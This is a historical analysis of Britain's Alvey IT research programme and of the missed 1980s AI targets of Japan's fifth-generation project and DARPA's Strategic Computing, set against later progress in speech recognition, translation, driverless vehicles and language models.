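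The research was to cost about £350 million, according to Hansard (1983), the official record of Parliament. Universities would do £50 million of it, fully funded by the state. Companies would do the other £300 million and pay half, which brought the state's share to £200 million. Keliher (1987), in *Policy-Making in Information Technology*, reports that the Department of Industry agreed to provide £110 million of this, the Science and Engineering Research Council £50 million and the defence ministry £40 million.

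The committee had wanted the state to pay 90 per cent of the cost of some industrial projects. Opposition peers estimated that this plan would cost the state about £234 million, which implies that about £85 million of the industrial work would have qualified for the higher rate. Patrick Jenkin, the industry secretary, rejected the 90 per cent rate because he thought that companies paying only a tenth of the cost would not be committed enough, and that the research could drift away from what industry needed.

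Lord Avebury, a Liberal, had the opposite worry, that too few companies would pay half the cost of research their rivals could use. Companies had to share their results with their partners and license them to others on reasonable terms.

Avebury's fear proved largely unfounded, since the programme committed £150 million to 115 firms for 198 projects, an average of about £760,000 per project. Jenkin's reasoning held up less well, because companies paid their half but the programme's evaluators still found a general lack of commercial follow-up.

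### How the projects worked

Oakley ran the programme with a small directorate, staffed partly by people on loan from industry. A typical project joined one or more companies with university groups. Rival companies could work together because the research was "pre-competitive", meaning it stopped before each company developed its own products.

Oakley was so keen on cooperation that he did not insist on one partner leading each project. He later realised that projects without strong management also tended to cooperate badly. Ostler thinks expert reviewers, more than Oakley, gave the programme its technical direction.

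Keliher, who interviewed 61 people for his thesis, argues that the committee's failure to state clear objectives let the largest firms steer the research towards their own short-term interests, especially in defence and telecommunications. His main example is the more than £70 million of public money spent on chips designed for particular applications. A spokesman for a software company called this policy "the electronics mafia ripping off the public purse", a charge that a senior government technologist rejected.

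Both men had a stake in the argument, but Lord Flowers, a scientist who supported Alvey, had already raised the same concern in a January 1984 debate. He warned that defence staff dominated the management of the chip programme and might misjudge commercial markets (Hansard, 1984). Keliher finished his thesis in 1987, while many projects were still running, so it is better evidence of how officials and companies made decisions than of what the research achieved.

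### Targets for money and people

The members of the Alvey Committee later agreed that they had offered an outline rather than a precise plan. The measurable commitments in the parliamentary statements and in ICL's account of its own project are mostly about money, people and project dates.

| Target | Date | Who set it |
|---|---|---|
| £350 million of research, £50 million of it in universities | Five years | Committee; the government accepted the scale |
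| 780 more graduates in subjects related to information technology | No year stated in the debate | Committee; the minister did not commit himself |
| 70 new university posts in information technology | 1983–84 | Government |
| 1,000 more postgraduate studentships | 1983–84 | Government |
| Four demonstration systems for benefits work, each built, tested and rebuilt | Early 1989 | The project's partners |

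A written answer in Hansard (1983) shows that the education secretary announced the figures for posts and studentships in December 1982 as part of a separate training programme, so they were not strictly Alvey targets. Flowers thought Britain needed to educate and employ at least twice as many graduates over five years for Alvey to "bear fruit within a decade".

The programme's larger aims had no measurable targets. Jenkin told Parliament that the programme would secure British industry's access to new technology, that companies would fully exploit the results in Britain, and that hundreds of thousands of future jobs would depend on information technology. He did not specify a market share, number of products or year, and he added that nobody could guarantee success.

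Alvey ran late, but therefore not in the same sense as DARPA's vision programme. Keliher expected it to end in June 1988, but the first large joint project was not announced until April 1984, and some research continued until 1990. These delays in starting and finishing projects are weak evidence that anyone had misjudged the difficulty of AI. The stronger criticism is that British industry did not become more competitive, which was the purpose of the funding.

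### AI under another name

British researchers chose the clumsy name IKBS deliberately. Georghiou (2018), in *To every thing there is a season*, recalls that leading AI academics wanted to avoid any association with the mathematician James Lighthill's very negative 1973 review of AI, and also disliked the loose label "expert systems". The review had badly damaged the field in Britain. Lighthill expected real benefits to be at least 25 years away, which was too pessimistic for narrow programs, since Digital was using R1 seven years later.

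The new name, "intelligent knowledge based systems" (IKBS), predates the Alvey report. *Proposals for R&D in Intelligent Knowledge Based Systems (IKBS)* (Sparck Jones, 1984) traces the first proposals to a subcommittee of the research council in May 1982. That September, the Alvey Committee proposed similar work on a larger scale, including knowledge-based systems, vision, speech and natural language, and logic programming.

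The consultant Erik Arnold evaluated this part of the programme and judged it a big success in reviving British AI. According to a summary of his report in *Contemporary Cybernetics*, Britain had very few AI scientists at the time of the Japanese announcement, and probably only one university department that could do the work. The revival was a real achievement in building research capacity, but that doesn't mean Britain could build a computer that understands speech.

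The programme's AI managers also oversaw research on parallel computers. In Alvey's largest project, Flagship, the computer manufacturer ICL, Imperial College London and the University of Manchester worked on a parallel machine for Hope, a functional language in which a program is an expression that the computer simplifies until only the answer is left. To work out (2 + 3) × (4 + 6), one processor can replace the first bracket with 5 while another replaces the second with 10, and either can then multiply the results. The programmer does not have to say which processor does what.

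Like ICOT, ICL hoped that the right kind of language would make parallel machines easy to program. It was more careful than ICOT about dates. The May 1987 issue of its technical journal (ICL 1987) described the company's projects in detail, but ICL's director of marketing and technical strategy wrote that the company was "making no predictions" about when fifth-generation technology as a whole would have a major effect on users.

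The AI researchers also suffered most from Oakley's decision to buy a new and untried computer, GEC's Series 63, in bulk only because it was British. Oakley later called this "an expensive mistake", but Ostler complains that he never quantified the loss in pounds or years of work. The evaluators found a similar problem in a project whose contract required British hardware. Someone likened the machine to a Trabant, a notoriously basic East German car, and its American rival to a Ferrari. The rule may have helped a British supplier, but it slowed research meant to make British industry competitive.

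### The large demonstrators

The committee had organised its research by technology, which Flowers thought was the programme's greatest deficiency. He wanted more "application pull", which DARPA had also built into its plan. The directorate responded mainly with a set of large demonstrators, in which companies would apply the new technologies to practical problems. It announced six initial studies in November and December 1983. One concerned machines to replace divers at offshore oil and gas fields, and another an intelligent alarm system for industrial plants. The other four covered welfare benefits, manufacturing, mobile information and speech.

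**The benefits system.** ICL began a 35-person project in April 1984 with the Department of Health and Social Security (DHSS), the software company Logica and three universities. They planned four systems, which would help officials draft rules, show people what they could claim, guide them through the forms, and support the staff who assessed claims.

One early pilot looked for "traps" in the rules, where a claimant who chooses the more attractive benefit at first cannot move to a higher one later. In a hypothetical case, benefit A pays £30 a week, while benefit B pays £25 a week in the first year and £40 after that, and nobody who has claimed A may switch to B. A claimant who chooses A is £260 ahead after one year but £260 behind after two. A program that applies the rules to many types of claimant can find such cases before a new law takes effect.

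The team also developed a way to use the same rule both forwards from facts, as R1 had, and backwards from questions, as MYCIN had. For example, if a rule grants a payment to parents with low incomes, the program can take a parent's low income and conclude that she qualifies. If she asks about the payment first, the program can use the rule to determine that it needs her income. The team also combined this method with arithmetic, which benefit rules need constantly, and believed that the combination was new.

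By May 1987 the researchers had built several pilots, some of which had led to dead ends, but not the final versions. Potential claimants had tried the form-filling program, and the team had compared it with paper forms. Charlie Portman, the project's leader at ICL, expected changes in the law to be much easier to make in a knowledge base than in ordinary code. XCON's upkeep gives reason to doubt this for a large system, though a change in the law at least comes with a written text. Portman's team was building systems for demonstration and experimental use, so even if it had fully succeeded by 1989, the DHSS would still have had to develop them for its offices.

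In the Design to Product project, GEC worked with Edinburgh University's AI department and the National Engineering Laboratory on an automated factory system. An engineer would enter a design concept, and the system would do most of the detailed design, plan the work, machine the parts and assemble them. It would also produce data for maintenance.

The description in Parliament did not specify a type of product or the amount of human help allowed beyond "a minimum". A system that made one simple bracket could arguably meet it, even though automating the production of car engines to that degree would be a historic achievement. Even a working demonstration would therefore be weak evidence that the approach was ready for ordinary factories. GEC was also losing ground in its markets by the end of Alvey, which made it a less promising company to commercialise the research.

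The electronics company Racal led the mobile information system project, a study of mobile terminals that would give drivers and business people new kinds of information. Its partners included the car maker British Leyland and the Transport and Road Research Laboratory. Georghiou calls the project an important step towards the cellular telephone service that Racal launched in 1985 as Vodafone.

The dates make this hard to accept in full. The study was announced in November 1983, so the service opened at most about two years later, and building a network takes much of that time. Racal must have been working on cellular radio largely independently of Alvey. The project may have added to Racal's expertise, but the fact that Vodafone carried telephone calls successfully is not evidence that the intelligent terminals worked.

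Plessey wanted to build a speech workstation, a word processor that people could operate entirely by voice, at a realistic price. It was counting on Alvey's progress in speech understanding, chips, software engineering and intelligent knowledge-based systems (IKBS), so a delay in any of them could hold up the product.

A dependable dictation machine was almost certainly out of reach by the end of the programme. Even Sphinx was limited to about 1,000 words in 1988. In May 1987, Oakley still wrote of the "eventual solution" of general-purpose speech recognition, which suggests he did not expect Plessey to solve it in the next year or two.

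### What the evaluators found

Researchers from the universities of Manchester and Sussex studied Alvey from 1983 to 1990, while it was running. *Real-time evaluation and the management of mission-oriented research* (Guy and Georghiou, 1989) presented the programme's aims, achievements and lessons before the work was complete. The final report was *Evaluation of the Alvey programme for advanced information technology* (Guy, 1991).

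Researchers who evaluate a programme as it runs can observe problems before the participants forget or reinterpret them, but they are less able to judge products that may take another ten years to appear. The trade department and the research council, which had both funded Alvey, commissioned the final report. The evaluators still reached an unwelcome conclusion, which makes their criticism more credible.

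Georghiou, one of the evaluators, summarises their findings as follows:

- The programme largely met its technological objectives.
- It strengthened university research and gave British industry new skills.
- It created a large research community and a model for cooperation that later programmes copied.
- Few firms were willing or able to exploit the results, and university researchers were particularly critical of their industrial partners.
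- Difficulties in recruiting and keeping staff held back progress.

Ostler was harsher, writing that Britain had less of a chip industry in 1990 than when Alvey began, and that software engineering was no closer to producing methods that industry could adopt. He accepted that the programme had produced a respectable body of research and better contacts between researchers, but found no evidence that it had made companies adopt new technology faster.

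Both verdicts can be true, because a project can produce the program or chip design its partners promised without making them stronger competitors. Ostler's comparison doesn't show that Alvey harmed the chip industry, which might have shrunk even more without the programme. He had worked for the government's successor programme from 1988 to 1990, so he knew the subject well but was not a detached observer.

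The National Audit Office also examined the programme's value for money before the research was complete, in *The Alvey Programme for Advanced Information Technology* (National Audit Office, 1988), and the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee (1988) published a report under the same title. The audit appeared in March 1988, about a year before the benefits project was due to finish. It could examine how departments managed the money, but it was too early to determine whether products would follow.

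Some results did reach users. ANSA, a project on software for networks of computers, was supposed to provide specifications from which its sponsors would write their own programs. Tech Monitor's *Why future distributed systems will likely include a little bit of Alvey* reports that the sponsors used ANSA's software directly instead. When its funding began to run out in 1989, the project obtained European money and new sponsors, including Siemens and France Telecom, and its team later set up a company. ANSA was a good outcome for collaborative research, though some of the benefits went to Britain's competitors.

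### Oakley's defence

Oakley conceded that Alvey had not yet led to many commercially successful products. In *Look Back in Alvey*, he argued that research funding could not create an industry by itself. Alvey had improved cooperation, trained skilled people and brought new techniques into companies, but years of high interest rates had discouraged British firms from investing in products.

High interest rates are a plausible part of the explanation, because a company has to spend money on factories, marketing and support long before a new product earns any. But they cannot explain why the committee gave up on a business case at its first meeting, or why the programme relied so heavily on companies used to government contracts. Bill Fawcett, who directed the chip programme, reasoned that if GEC and Plessey would not have done the work without Alvey's money, either they or Alvey had misjudged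 the work's value. But he did not know whom else to support, because they were the companies in the business.

Georghiou offers a better defence of the directorate. Margaret Thatcher's government disliked subsidising work close to the market, so it confined Alvey to early research and gave companies little help with the later stages. This shifts much of the blame for the commercial disappointment from Oakley to the ministers who had promised that industry would exploit the results. The companies still bear some blame, because they agreed to the terms knowing where public funding would stop.

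### Why there was no second Alvey

In 1986, well before Alvey ended, a committee under Sir Austin Bide began to consider what should follow it, with support from industry and government departments. Stansell reports in *U.K. Panel Seeks $1.5 Billion to Extend Alvey Computer Project* that the committee recommended $800 million for research and $700 million for applications over five years. Nearly half the money would have gone to applications, which Alvey had neglected.

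The government had been moving in another direction. According to a question in Hansard (1985), the minister for information technology believed any continuation would need less public money, more commercial finance and more European cooperation. His colleague John Butcher replied that the remarks were not meant so precisely, but they turned out to be a fairly good guide to what followed.

Much of the cooperation moved to ESPRIT, the European Community's programme. *The Bureaucratic Imperative* (Ringrose, 1994) gives its budget as 4.7 billion ECU, the Community's currency unit, over ten years. In April 1988 the MP Jeremy Bray complained in the Commons that substituting ESPRIT for a new Alvey programme had left British companies without support for applying new techniques (Hansard, 1988). His complaint fits the evaluators' finding that applying the research had been the weak point throughout.

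The government gave Alvey's domestic successor less than £60 million over three years. That is under £20 million a year, less than half the £40 million a year it gave Alvey. Ostler elsewhere puts the cut in funds for domestic collaboration at 90 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with his own totals. The new rules limited how much of the money could go to industry, and few companies took up the offer.

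Timothy Walker, who directed Alvey's successor, argued that repeating Alvey made no sense, because a second attempt would be unnecessary if the first had lowered the barriers to collaboration and would fail if the first had failed. But Alvey's purpose was not only collaboration. It also paid for research, and a team that has learnt to work together still needs money for its next project. Walker also overlooked the possibility that the first programme had partly worked and needed different rules, such as the support for applications that Bide's committee proposed.

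A better case for reducing the subsidy came from John Fairclough, the government's chief scientific adviser, who pointed out that Alvey had mostly supported companies that already relied on public money for their research. More subsidy might have deepened that dependence. Ostler thought companies might eventually invest more wisely if they had to risk their own funds, but he also saw the harm in stopping so suddenly. Oakley said the AI strategy had always been a ten-year programme, yet by 1988 the officials responsible for it no longer worked to that timescale. University groups had expanded because of a five-year commitment, and their researchers now had to look to Europe or industry to fund the next five years.

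## Why the targets were missed, and what later reached them

Researchers in Japan and the United States met some of the planners' targets on time. Most of the others took 5 to 35 years longer than planned, and researchers seldom reached them with the methods in the plans. Many targets had no defined threshold for success, so the table gives a test for each.

| Target | Test for "reached" | Promised for | At the deadline | First reached | Method |
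|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel inference machine (Japan) | 100 million LIPS | 1990, later 1992 | 150 million LIPS | 1992 | Hundreds of special processors |
| Speech, 1,000 words (US) | Fewer than 10 per cent of words wrong, with a simple grammar | 1988 | About 6 per cent wrong | 1988 | Statistical models trained on recordings |
| Dictation, 10,000 words (both) | The public can buy a program that takes continuous dictation | 1990 (Japan), 1992 (US) | Laboratory tests with 5,000 and 20,000 words | 1997, after training on the user's voice | Statistical models trained on recordings |
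| Machine translation (Japan) | An editor can leave nine sentences in ten unchanged | 1990 | ICOT had not built a translator | Late 2010s, for some languages and texts | Neural networks trained on translated texts |
| Off-road driving (US) | 50 km over rough ground with nobody in control | 1992 | Cancelled in 1988 after runs of a few kilometres | 2005, along a given corridor | Laser scanners, satellite positioning and machine learning |
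| Off-road driving without satellites or a mapped route (US) | The vehicle finds its own way over unfamiliar ground | 1992 | As above | 2025, according to DARPA | Neural networks and other machine learning |
| Reconnaissance (US) | A driverless vehicle finds and reports targets | 1992 | DARPA had dropped the goal in 1987 | Mid-2020s, in a staged test | Machine learning, with a human operator |
| Conversational planning aid (US) | A user can work out a plan in ordinary conversation | 1990 | Programs that answered questions about ships | 1990s for narrow research tasks, about 2023 for general use | Large language models |

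DARPA set no date for the land vehicle's full mission, so the table uses 1992, the target date for its most advanced vision objective. The years for translation and planning aids are approximate because these systems improved gradually and people can reasonably disagree about when they became good enough.

### Dictation and translation

In 1997 Dragon Systems began selling NaturallySpeaking, which let people dictate to a personal computer at a normal pace. Like Sphinx, it used hidden Markov models. DARPA had wanted a system that worked for any speaker, but each NaturallySpeaking user first had to read a text aloud so that the program could adapt to their voice. Later products removed this step, and neural networks greatly reduced errors in the 2010s.

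The test in the table is stricter than the Japanese target, which specified a vocabulary but no error rate. Under the target as written, the laboratories that took DARPA's 20,000-word test in November 1992 could have claimed success just two years late.

Translation took much longer. Around 1990, researchers at IBM trained a program on the records of the Canadian Parliament, which exist in both English and French. The program estimated from these records which English and French words tend to be translations of each other, so nobody had to write the rules. Programs like this could convey the gist of a text, but they often got the word order wrong, especially between languages as different as English and Japanese. Google began moving its public translation service to neural networks in 2016. These take the whole sentence into account when choosing each word, and their translations were much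 more fluent.

The late 2010s is a reasonable estimate for business and technical texts in widely used languages. It is probably too early for literature, or for languages with few translated texts to learn from. The other half of the Japanese target, a cost of at most 30 per cent of that of human translation, is even harder to date because the cost depends on how much checking an editor still has to do.

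### Driving off road

DARPA's land vehicle reached 5 km/h and completed about 75 per cent of its runs in cross-country trials in 1987 and 1988, according to *DARPA’s Impact on AI*. DARPA's next major attempt was a 2004 race, which offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle could drive itself across 142 miles (229 km) of the Mojave Desert. Of the 106 teams that applied, 15 reached the final, and none came close to finishing. Buntz (2025) writes in *DARPA Grand Challenge at 21* that the best vehicle travelled 7.5 miles (12 km) before getting stuck on a rock.

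DARPA doubled the prize and held a second race in October 2005. Stanley, a modified Volkswagen from Stanford University, won by driving 132 miles (212 km) in just under 6 hours and 54 minutes, an average of about 31 km/h. In *DARPA's Impact on AI*, Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, counts five finishers, though other passages in the article give four and six.

Stanley drove more than four times the 50 km in the 1983 plan, but its task was easier in some ways. DARPA gave each team a corridor of satellite coordinates to follow, so Stanley did not have to plan a route from a digital map, as the 1987 land vehicle had done off road, or work out its position from landmarks. It still had to find safe ground within the corridor. At Beer Bottle Pass, a cliff road with hairpin bends, the Stanford team judged that driving 66 cm further left would have been fatal in many places.

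DARPA took up the harder version in 2021 with its RACER programme, which developed driving software for any suitably equipped vehicle. *RACER's Finish Line* (Shortridge, 2026), a DARPA video, announces that the software can drive off road without satellite positioning or a mapped route. *Autonomous "Grand Challenge" program from DARPA reaching endpoint* (Daigle, 2026) adds that vehicles crossed complex terrain without human intervention in the final tests of late 2025. Both accounts rely on DARPA, and neither gives a distance or a failure rate, so they support the claim that the vehicles can drive this way, but not that they can do so reliably.

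It is also unclear whether these vehicles can match the 60 km/h of the 1983 plan. About halfway through the programme, RACER's manager, Stuart Young, said in an interview that the goal was to keep up with an M1 Abrams tank (AFCEA, *DARPA Envisions Commercial Uses for Autonomous Off-Road Vehicles*). He said the tank averages about 28 km/h over varied ground. An average is not directly comparable with a top speed, and Young expected the vehicles to go much faster on trails.

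The closest match to the reconnaissance mission is a test at Fort Knox in Kentucky, described in OKDIARIO's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox*, a Spanish news report based on a US Army article. An operator sent four driverless vehicles to investigate a simulated threat. The lead vehicle drove up a track, detected a possible target halfway up a hill and stopped for orders. The operator received a cropped picture of each detection and had to approve the simulated rocket strike that followed.

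This is recognisably the mission DARPA imagined in 1983, but the operator still marked out a passable corridor for the vehicles, and the organisers had placed the targets. The armed forces are also only beginning to buy such vehicles. *Marine Corps inks first contract for autonomous ground vehicle production* (Williams, 2026) reports a contract worth nearly $20 million for vehicles to support air defence.

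Driverless vehicles have progressed much further on roads. Buntz reports that by mid-2025 the American company Waymo was selling more than 250,000 rides a week, and its cars had covered 96 million miles with no human driver. Driverless cars often use maps accurate to 5 or 10 centimetres. Young found that even the best maps available to RACER lacked the detail his vehicles needed, and a battle can make any map out of date.

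### Planning by conversation

In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Rochester built programs that could plan train routes in conversation with a user. The programs handled only a small, simplified railway, so they met DARPA's 1990 objective in form but fell far short of a battle-management aid.

DARPA returned to military planning in the late 1990s with the Command Post of the Future. *DARPA's Impact on AI* describes a design that included automated reasoning, speech, gesture and shared displays. By the time the Army adopted the system, the developers had cut it down to the shared displays. Commanders evidently found it useful to see and edit the same map, and this did not require the computer to understand them.

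A later DARPA programme, the Personalized Assistant that Learns, led to Siri, which Apple built into its phones in 2011. Siri mostly handled single requests, such as setting a reminder. Programs that could discuss almost any plan at length became widely available only with ChatGPT in late 2022 and its successors. These use large language models, neural networks trained to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text. They clearly pass the test of ordinary conversation, but they can still state false things confidently, so a commander would have to check their plans.

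### Rules and examples

Every target in the table that was met late depended on learning from examples. The planners had expected people to write down most of the knowledge the systems needed, a method that had already proved slow for expert systems.

The way the two desert vehicles used colour shows why this mattered outdoors. The land vehicle of the 1980s relied on a fixed rule that the road was bluer than the dirt, which could fail in shade. Stanley's laser scanners measured the shape of the ground for 30 to 40 metres ahead. Its software found the smooth ground nearby, learned its colour from the camera picture and looked for the same colour further away. When the light or the surface changed, the software learned the new colour, so the programmers didn't have to know in advance what the road would look like.

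But programmers still wrote much of Stanley's knowledge by hand. Buntz describes 100,000 lines of code that used features the programmers chose and fairly simple learning methods. The result supports combining engineering with learning, but it doesn't show that learning alone was enough.

RACER's team also found that there were too many kinds of terrain to record them all, so it could not rely only on large neural networks trained on labelled pictures. The team added self-supervised learning, in which a vehicle produces some of its own training data. For instance, it can drive over a patch of grass, record how rough the ride was and use this to judge similar grass later. The team also used inverse reinforcement learning, which uses a skilled driver's choices to infer what the driver was trying to achieve or avoid.

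Even so, Young told AFCEA that the software encountered barbed-wire fences at one site and had no category for them. This resembles the brittleness of expert systems, but developers can often fill the gaps in a learning program with new examples instead of working out how a new rule will affect thousands of old ones.

The failure of hand-written knowledge explains why the original approach stalled, but it explains less well why success took so long. Researchers already had learning methods in the 1980s, and ALVINN learned to steer on roads in 1989. If DARPA had put all its vision money into neural networks in 1983, it would probably still have missed its 1992 target, because the networks that later worked needed far more data and computing power than anyone had then.

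### Special machines and ordinary chips

DARPA's 1983 plan assumed that better circuits would speed up single-processor computers by at most 20 to 30 per cent a year. Compounded over ten years, that would make them about 6 to 14 times as fast. This is why DARPA relied so heavily on parallel machines.

ICOT's experience suggests a much higher rate. In 1982 the fastest Prolog system ran at roughly 30,000 LIPS on a DEC-20. In late 1993 ICOT's KLIC software reached 3.7 million LIPS on a DEC workstation, a gain of about 120 times in eleven years, or roughly 55 per cent a year. Part of the gain came from better software, and a step in KL1 is not quite the same as a step in Prolog. But the rate is close to the 50 per cent a year that computer architects usually give for single processors from the mid-1980s to the early 2000s, or about 58 times in a decade.

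The planners may have predicted circuit speeds correctly and still underestimated how fast computers would become, because better designs added to the gains from faster circuits. As chips gained transistors, designers used them to start one instruction before the last had finished and to keep data close to the processor. Many also adopted RISC designs, which use simple instructions that a chip can carry out quickly.

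The higher rate badly hurt special hardware. A special machine that started 50 times faster than an ordinary one would keep its lead for about 15 years if ordinary machines got 30 per cent faster each year, but for less than 10 years if they got 50 per cent faster. Special machines also took several years to design and sold in small numbers, so they often had little of their advantage left when they reached users.

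In his 1992 evaluation of the Japanese project, Warren observed that RISC processors were already running Prolog at least as fast as ICOT's PSI workstations. He thought commercial parallel computers such as the Sequent Symmetry might come close to ICOT's PIM machines if someone ported the software to them. PIM's peak speed of 150 million LIPS equalled that of about 40 of the workstations that ran KLIC a year later. Ordinary chips were getting 50 per cent faster each year, and at that rate a single workstation would have caught up by about 2003.

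Another problem was that few people could program DARPA's parallel machines. Stephen Squires, who ran the agency's research on parallel computers, put some of his hardware money into software and for a time insisted that new machines run real applications. But Roland and Shiman write that most symbolic AI was sequential and hard to divide among processors. In May 1993, government auditors criticised DARPA for overemphasising hardware when software was still too primitive to make such machines useful. Thinking Machines, one of the two makers the agency had favoured, filed for bankruptcy the following year.

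Special hardware can succeed. Buntz notes that Tesla designed its own chips for neural networks, which perform about 73 trillion operations per second each. Most of a neural network's computing time goes to regular multiplication and addition, which engineers can divide among thousands of small processors in advance. This work is more like the signal processing in DARPA's plan than the symbolic reasoning that ICOT designed its machines for. Chips for neural networks also have an enormous market, which Lisp machines never had.

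### Estimates and actual computers

Faster computers helped, but DARPA's estimates of the speed each task needed were too high for some tasks and too low for others. The table compares these estimates with the computers that later did similar work.

| Task | DARPA's estimate in 1983, operations per second | Later computer, operations per second | Later computer compared with the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
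| Dictation, 10,000 words | 20 billion | Personal computer of 1997: at most about 0.4 billion | 2 per cent or less |
| Off-road driving | 10 billion to 100 billion, or 1 trillion | Stanley in 2005: roughly 6 billion to 18 billion | Near the bottom of the lower estimate |
| Conversation | 1 billion | Small language model of the 2020s: about 200 billion | About 200 times |

The table's figure for Stanley is based on its six Pentium M processors, each assumed to perform 1 billion to 3 billion instructions per second. The language model has 10 billion weights and needs about two operations per weight to produce a token (a word or part of a word), so producing ten tokens a second takes 200 billion operations a second. A 1983 instruction and an operation on a modern chip are different amounts of work, so only the large differences mean much.

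The speech estimate was far too high, even considering that the 1997 program adapted to one speaker. The language estimate was far too low, and training a language model takes vastly more computing than running it. DARPA's planners could not have calculated how much computing a method would need before anyone had invented it. They had also expected a vocabulary of 15,000 words to be enough for military conversation.

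The lower estimate for driving was surprisingly accurate, although Stanley's lasers and satellite receiver did some of the work that the planners had expected vision to do. Even Stanley's computers would have been out of reach in 1992. If processor speeds grew 50 per cent a year, six comparable processors in 1992 would have been about 200 times slower, with a combined speed of 30 million to 90 million instructions per second. Slow computers are therefore a good explanation for why no vehicle drove like Stanley in 1992.

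Slow computers are a poor explanation for the failure of the 2004 DARPA Grand Challenge. Processors could hardly have doubled in speed in the 18 months before the 2005 race, but the longest distance driven by any vehicle rose from 12 km to 212 km. The Stanford team, which won in 2005, credited machine learning and extensive testing. By then computers were fast enough, and the remaining problem was software.

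### Linked schedules

DARPA's linked timelines made delays more likely with every part that had to be ready. Suppose the land vehicle needed six new things: a vision program, a navigation expert system, a parallel computer, tools for programming it, smaller chips and software to connect everything. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being ready on time, independently of the others, the chance of having all six would be 0.8<sup>6</sup>, or 26 per cent. To raise that to 80 per cent, each would need a 96 per cent chance.

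In practice the chances were not independent. A shortage of AI specialists could delay several parts at once, and a good year for funding could help them all. When parts tend to succeed or fail together, the chance that all six arrive on time is higher, somewhere between 26 and 80 per cent, but still lower than people would guess from looking at each part separately.

Roland and Shiman give similar importance to connecting the parts and identify software, especially expert systems, as the weak link. Computers became dramatically faster while AI advanced much more slowly, and DARPA's plan had no good way to use the faster computers until AI caught up.

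Stanley also had many parts, and its software alone had six main groups of functions, from reading the sensors to controlling the vehicle. But having many parts was much less risky because most of them already worked. Stanford could buy the car, the lasers, the satellite receiver and the processors before the team began, so most of the uncertainty was in the software.

Linked schedules cannot explain why an individual part was late. DARPA's vision researchers missed their objectives for complex terrain even apart from the delays to the computer and the vehicle. The links made a difficult schedule harder to meet, but the most difficult part would probably have caused the project to miss it anyway.

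### Bold dates and early cuts

Sponsors clearly influenced the dates, since Cooper needed specific payoffs to sell Strategic Computing to Congress. This helps explain why the dates were early, but not why outdoor vision was hard. A more cautious DARPA might have promised the same vehicle for 2005, and that forecast would now look accurate.

Politicians sometimes set bold dates themselves. In its defence legislation for fiscal year 2001, Congress set a goal of making a third of operational ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. This was far more optimistic than most of DARPA's goals in 1983, since the Marine Corps signed its first production contract for autonomous ground vehicles only in 2026. The goal was still useful because, as Buntz explains, it led DARPA to start its desert races. A prize does not require anyone to forecast success, so when nobody won the million dollars in 2004, DARPA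 could hold the race again, changing almost nothing except the size of the prize.

The idea that sponsors stopped too soon is harder to defend. Japan offers the best comparison, because ICOT received its full ten years of funding and then an extension, but still did not produce the translator or the conversational computer that the committee had proposed in 1981. In the United States, DARPA kept funding Carnegie Mellon's work on driverless vehicles after cancelling the Autonomous Land Vehicle, but the first long desert drive came 17 years after the cancellation.

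Budget cuts probably did some harm by changing what researchers worked on. Roland and Shiman think Squires stopped trying to match his machines to AI during the budget crisis of 1986 and 1987, and afterwards pursued speed for its own sake. With more money, he might have kept trying. But he had already tried for some time without much success, and symbolic programs were already hard to run on parallel machines before the cuts.

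### What the speech results rule out

Speech researchers had the same sponsor as the vision researchers, worked under the same kind of plan with target dates, and went through the same budget crisis, yet they kept roughly to their schedule. Ambitious deadlines and budget cuts alone therefore cannot explain the failures elsewhere, although they may have added to the difficulty of the work.

Learning from data is the explanation that best fits the speech results, since it spared the laboratories most of the work of knowledge acquisition. The explanation that linked schedules held projects back also fits, since a speech group needed only recordings and a reasonably fast computer, and could make progress without waiting for a vehicle, an aircraft or a machine with a thousand processors.

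Speech researchers benefited from faster workstations, but they succeeded without special hardware and with much less computing power than the 20 billion instructions per second that planners had thought necessary. Waiting for a computer that fast might have delayed their work by years.

Speech was also easier for machines to learn. A transcript gives the correct answer for every word in a recording, and the possible answers come from a fixed list. With a picture of a hillside, somebody has to decide which bushes a vehicle can drive over, and the answer depends on the vehicle. The success in speech is therefore good evidence against explanations for the missed targets that applied equally to speech, but weaker evidence that the same methods would have solved vision by 1992.

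The speech laboratories also competed on common tests, as the desert race teams later did. The land vehicle's demonstrations involved one contractor on a familiar road, so they did little to help DARPA learn which approach to outdoor vision deserved more money.

### Targets and commitments

Defenders of the programmes can fairly reply that the researchers met several important targets and that some of the others were never commitments. The first two rows of the opening table are clear successes. The Japanese targets for translation and dictation came from the 1981 committee, and ICOT did not adopt them as its work plan. Warren argued for comparing ICOT with similar institutions elsewhere.

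No other laboratory had built the committee's translator by 1992 either, so there is little reason to think that better management in Tokyo would have produced one. The missed target is therefore weak evidence against ICOT's researchers, but it does show that the committee's date was too early for any laboratory to meet.

DARPA's 1983 plan introduces the 50 km reconnaissance mission with the words "imagine a reconnaissance vehicle" and presents it as an example of what the technology might do, so it is too harsh to treat every detail of the mission as a promise for 1992. But the plan also lists dated objectives for vision, which DARPA used to schedule research and to ask Congress for money. DARPA's researchers missed the objectives for both 1990 and 1992.

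## What the failures changed in later forecasting

By the early 1990s, many AI researchers had given up on building complete intelligent machines and were working on separate problems such as speech or planning. Some no longer called their work AI, and DARPA was judging speech laboratories by their scores on shared tests. All these changes followed the national programmes' promises of 1981 to 1983, but participants directly blamed the programmes only for the retreat to separate problems, and even that had begun before DARPA cancelled the land vehicle.

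### Separate problems

Brachman, Gunning and Burke, who worked in DARPA's computing office in the 2000s, make the clearest connection between the failures and what followed. They write in *DARPA's Impact on AI* that the failures of the land vehicle and the Pilot's Associate set the stage for decades of research in isolated fields. They also suggest that the lack of a big success may have started a mild AI winter, in which DARPA kept funding AI but avoided grand visions. Their office began a new effort to build integrated systems in 2002, so they had some reason to describe the years before it as a gap.

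DARPA began to retreat from general AI during Strategic Computing itself. Saul Amarel, who took over its computing office in 1985, already thought the search for general AI systems was too ambitious. *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI* (Salisbury, 2020) gives the example of a vision system for navigation that researchers could not turn into a good one for manufacturing. DARPA's managers later drafted a plan for the programme's second phase that moved "machine intelligence" from its own block in the pyramid of technologies into "software".

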